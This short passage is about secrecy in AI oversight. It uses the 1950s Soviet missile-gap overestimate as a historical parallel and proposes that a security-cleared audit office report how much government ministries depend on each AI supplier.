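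The secrecy that protects intelligence agencies' sources also makes their mistakes harder to catch. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The Air Force stood to gain more missiles and bombers from that forecast, and few people outside the government could check it. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. A photograph of a data center would not settle a similar argument about AI, because it cannot show which model is running inside.

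Pozniak and Sania suggest secure access for evaluators and redacted descriptions of models. These would help outsiders judge whether a model works, but to judge who has power over whom, outsiders would need different facts, some of which are not very sensitive. A national audit office with security clearance could report how many ministries depend on each AI supplier and how many months each ministry would need to replace it, without revealing what any ministry uses its models for.
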